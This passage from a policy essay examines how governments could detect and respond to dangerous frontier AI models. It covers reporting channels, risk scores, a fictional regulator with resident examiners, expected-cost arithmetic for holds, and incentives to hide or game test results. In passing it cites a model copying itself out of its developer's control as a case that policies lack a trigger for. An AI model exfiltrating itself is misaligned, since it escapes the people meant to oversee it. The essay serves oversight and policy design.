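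Developers cannot detect everything. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. Company policies also have no clear trigger for some cases that fall between categories. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of the developer's control but fails to improve itself.

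### From a report to a response

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a two-layer system for models that developers use internally. In the first layer, anyone who finds a danger reports it to a government coordinator, which passes it to one of four expert groups. The groups cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group has a response planned in advance, such as cutting a model off from networks, so nobody has to invent one during an emergency. The coordinator could also notice when the same jailbreak worked at two companies, which neither company could see alone.

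The second layer sets precautions in advance using three measures:

- **Compute at risk** multiplies a model's training computation by two scores between 0 and 1, for how independently the model can act and how many systems and users it reaches.
- **Red-team hours** count how long experts have spent attacking the model, with more weight for independent testers and those with deeper access. On Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours with full access to the model's internals count as 100, but 100 hours through the ordinary interface count as 20.
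- **Alignment robustness** scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

A powerful, brittle or little-tested model would need stricter isolation, slower deployment and more outside audits. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities were rising quickly.

The first measure suits a model that might act harmfully on its own, but it would underrate one that is dangerous because of the information it can provide. A model that only answers questions for a few hundred users would score low on independence and reach, even if one of those users could use its answers to build a weapon. Mehta partly deals with this by tightening the controls as soon as a model fails a dangerous-capability test, whatever its results on the other measures.

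Mehta has not run any experiments and presents the measures as estimates to test in exercises. The comparison with banking is loose, as Mehta accepts, because nobody can audit a model's capability the way they would audit a balance sheet, and no central bank can rescue the public after a catastrophe.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* follows an invented developer, Unicorn AI, through its first year under an invented law. The government approves and publishes Unicorn's safety framework, and a team of 10 to 12 examiners is permanently based at the company. Unicorn must give notice 45 days before its own staff start using a new model. Specialists from a national laboratory then have 30 days to test the model without its safeguards. If they find no problems, Unicorn can go ahead.

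In the story, examiners find that the model is better at hacking than Unicorn's own tests had suggested and has crossed a threshold in Unicorn's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a plan for more tests and safeguards. Staff cannot use the model in the meantime, because Unicorn's framework requires a halt. The dispute ends within weeks, the public never hears of it, and the government does not need its emergency powers. Later, the government requires every developer to use the better testing method.

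Holding a company to its own written threshold is attractive because the company can hardly call the rule unreasonable and officials do not have to prove from scratch that the model is dangerous. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) likewise calls for states to be able to verify and enforce such commitments. This approach works only if somebody can reject a lax threshold, which is why government approval of the framework matters.

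The story is easier than real life, though, because Unicorn gives way within a week. It doesn't show what would happen if the company went to court. The examiners would also be expensive. With Unicorn, the system covers twelve companies, so the government would need 120 to 144 examiners. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $36 million to $43 million a year, roughly four times CAISI's whole budget, not including the cost of testing models.

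A simulation could compare different escalation ladders before anyone builds one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers, investors, a news outlet and a regulator. In some runs, language models made the strategic decisions for the developers, investors and regulator. The regulator's ladder rose from voluntary commitments through public advisories, compulsory disclosure and audits to sanctions. The regulator responded more strongly as a developer's rate of incidents rose, and it normally had to wait between interventions. Its audits could slow a developer's research but could not block a model.

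In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. This is only suggestive, and because Dave and colleagues used the same regulator in every reported run, their results do not show whether a different escalation ladder would work better. They did test whether secret benchmarks are harder to game than public ones, which matters for the objections below.

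### How likely must a catastrophe be?

Officials will rarely be sure that a model is dangerous, so the law has to let them act on a probability. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a short hold on a model costs $0.5 billion in lost sales and delayed benefits, and averts a catastrophe that would cost $50 billion. The hold is worth its cost if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1 percent. Before any test, officials put the chance that a new model would cause such a catastrophe at 0.5 percent, so they let it go ahead.

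Suppose 50 out of 10,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. The test flags 40 of the dangerous models and about 498 of the 9,950 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 40 in 538 chance of being dangerous, or about 7 percent. That is well above 1 percent, but more than nine in ten flagged models are safe.

If a second, independent test also flags the model, the chance that it is dangerous rises to about 56 percent, because the second test correctly flags 32 of the 40 dangerous models and wrongly flags only about 25 of the 498 safe ones.

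A long ban costs much more than a short hold. If it costs $5 billion, it makes sense only when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent, which one positive test does not reach and two do. After the first positive result, officials have three main choices:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release the model | $3.7 billion, which is a 7.4 percent chance of a $50 billion harm |
| Ban it at once | $5 billion |
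| Hold it, retest, and ban it only if the second test is also positive | About $1.8 billion |

The third figure has three parts. The hold costs $0.5 billion. A 10.6 percent chance of a second positive result and a $5 billion ban adds about $0.53 billion. A 1.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous but the second test misses it adds about $0.74 billion.

A clean second test still leaves a chance of about 1.7 percent, more than three times the starting figure. Officials might then allow a limited release to vetted customers while watching for problems.

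The second test helps this much only if it is independent. If it reused the same volunteers and questions, it could repeat the first test's mistakes and add almost nothing, just as INPO and the NRC both made the same mistake at Davis-Besse. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, on the same day the NRC reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety, it also announced that it rated the plant among the country's best.

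Nobody knows the true starting probability. If it were ten times lower, one positive test would raise it only to about 0.8 percent, just short of justifying a hold, but two would raise it to about 11 percent. The size of the harm matters as much. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a $0.5 billion hold would be worthwhile once the chance of one reached 0.05 percent. Officials would then have reason to hold every new model until it had passed a test.

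### Steps for the biological test

For the developer with a worrying result three weeks before release, a law based on these numbers could work as follows:

1. The developer reports the result to a government agency within two days, even if it doubts the result.
2. The report starts a 30-day hold on the release without an order from anyone. Only staff who are testing or improving the safeguards may use the model.
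3. Testers chosen by the agency repeat the experiment with new volunteers and new questions, and try to break the safeguards.
4. By day 25, a named official allows the release, limits it or issues a longer order, and gives written reasons for any of these.
5. If the official misses the deadline, the hold continues for 15 days and the case passes to a second official.

The decision should belong to an official, who can make a competitor with a similar model wait without raising the constitutional problems that private regulators face in the United States. A private tester may understand the result better, but it lacks this power. The developer should not decide, because it bears most of the cost of a delay but only a small part of the harm from an epidemic.

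It is harder to choose what should happen by default if the agency makes no decision. In the Unicorn scenario, a model goes ahead if the testers find nothing within 30days, on the argument that a review with no deadline could hold it indefinitely. That is fair to a developer whose model has shown no sign of danger, since an understaffed agency could otherwise block a product by ignoring it. In the example above, the danger is about 15 times more likely after a failed test, so there is a good case for holding the model by default. The hold should still expire eventually unless an official renews it and gives reasons.

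### Would companies stop looking?

If a bad test result triggers a costly hold, a developer has a reason not to run the test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports similar behavior after cyberattacks, when firms sometimes bury the findings of their own investigations for fear that a court will treat them as proof of negligence.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have an incentive not to look for risks even without a reporting duty. A developer can avoid writing down what it knows unless it has a duty to keep records, which would also let courts and the public compare how carefully each developer looked. A reporting duty therefore needs a testing duty alongside it, or a developer could avoid reporting by not testing. Resident examiners would help, because they could ask why an evaluation that used to take six weeks now takes two.

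Fines alone would have to be very large to deter concealment. If a hold would cost the developer $200 million and officials discover one in five concealed results, concealing a result saves money on average unless the fine is above $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. If inspectors and whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to four in five, a fine of $250 million would be enough. The law could also promise not to punish a developer for a problem that it reports promptly, as aviation rules do for pilots, though the hold would still apply.

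### Gamed tests

Developers can also game a test that they do run, for example by training a model on similar questions. Keeping the questions secret can help. In a simulation by Dave and colleagues, secrecy brought scores closer to what users experienced on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but moved them further away on the other three.

The three got worse because the secret version rewarded a slightly different mix of skills. One medical benchmark was meant to measure mainly knowledge, but its secret version gave more credit for reasoning, which the simulated developers were already good at. Scores rose, although the models served doctors no better. The simulation measured user satisfaction rather than danger, and its creators chose how the secret tests differed. But a regulator could make the same mistake if its secret biological test rewarded general scientific reasoning more than the specific skills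 an attacker would need. It should therefore also check its secret tests against experiments with people.

Mehta proposes that developers publish both their own risk score and one calculated by a standard method, so that a large gap would stand out. The latest international banking standards go further and limit the gap, so a bank that uses its own risk models cannot reduce its calculated risk below 72.5 percent of the standard figure. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to let a developer's own test outweigh a much worse result from the standard one.

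### Political misuse and secrecy

Mehta warns that officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, demand backdoors or retaliate against a developer that had fallen out of favor. The proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials may use reports, court review, and an expiry date, so that the system lapses unless legislators renew it. Yet Mehta suggests that reports go first to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the office behind the Fable 5 order. A developer would hesitate to volunteer bad news to that bureau. Developers would probably report more to a separate office with a duty to pass on serious cases.

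An automatic hold applies to any developer that crosses a threshold, so it leaves less room for favoritism than an order that an official can choose to issue. The written reasons in the fourth step address the danger that officials let a friendly company's model through. Someone outside the government has to be able to see whether officials met the deadline. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that regulation ends up "captured and corrupted by money power" unless a third party joins the state and business. For AI, the third party could be an independent evaluator with a right to publish when a hold begins and ends.

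Publishing more than that could be dangerous. Details of a biological result could help an attacker, and even a bare warning could help a competitor. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that can warn others only by showing evidence of a dangerous capability, which also gives them some indication of how far its research has advanced. In the model, a rival sometimes responds by making its next investment sooner. Paying developers to report produces more warnings, but each warning becomes more likely to speed the rival up.

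Ding also shows that if a developer gains from warning only by reducing the risk of an accident that would also hurt it, its voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall, because it would stay silent if warning did not reduce that risk. This reasoning does not apply to warnings required by law, so those should be confidential at first.

Anyone reporting a finding confidentially needs a secure place to send it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that the US government had no clear office to receive such reports and no way to settle disputes between companies and their evaluators over how serious a finding was. It warned that people without a trusted channel may go public too early and alert attackers. Once the danger has passed, the agency receiving the reports could publish how many it received, how many holds followed and how long each decision took.

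### Models that never leave the company

A rule that sets deadlines by counting back from a model's release date does not cover models that the developer keeps for itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It recommends mandatory reporting on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and possibly resident inspectors like those of the NRC.

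In the biological case, a release hold alone would leave the model available to any employee who wanted to misuse it and to anyone who stole an employee's password. A complete ban on internal use would prevent the developer from running the model to fix its safeguards. The second step above therefore limits internal access instead of ending it.

Automated research may be a greater danger inside the company than biology. A model that automates research can speed up the development of the next model while the agency is still examining the current one. Unicorn must report every quarter how much of its research runs without people and how much of the output a person reviews. When the automated share of its testing work jumps by more than 40 percent, Unicorn has four business days to tell the government. The examiners make their own estimates, so underreporting would be risky. However, the scenario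 leaves open what the government should do if the figures are accurate and alarming. The lead examiner can recommend stricter standards, but the automated researchers may have finished the next model before those standards take effect.
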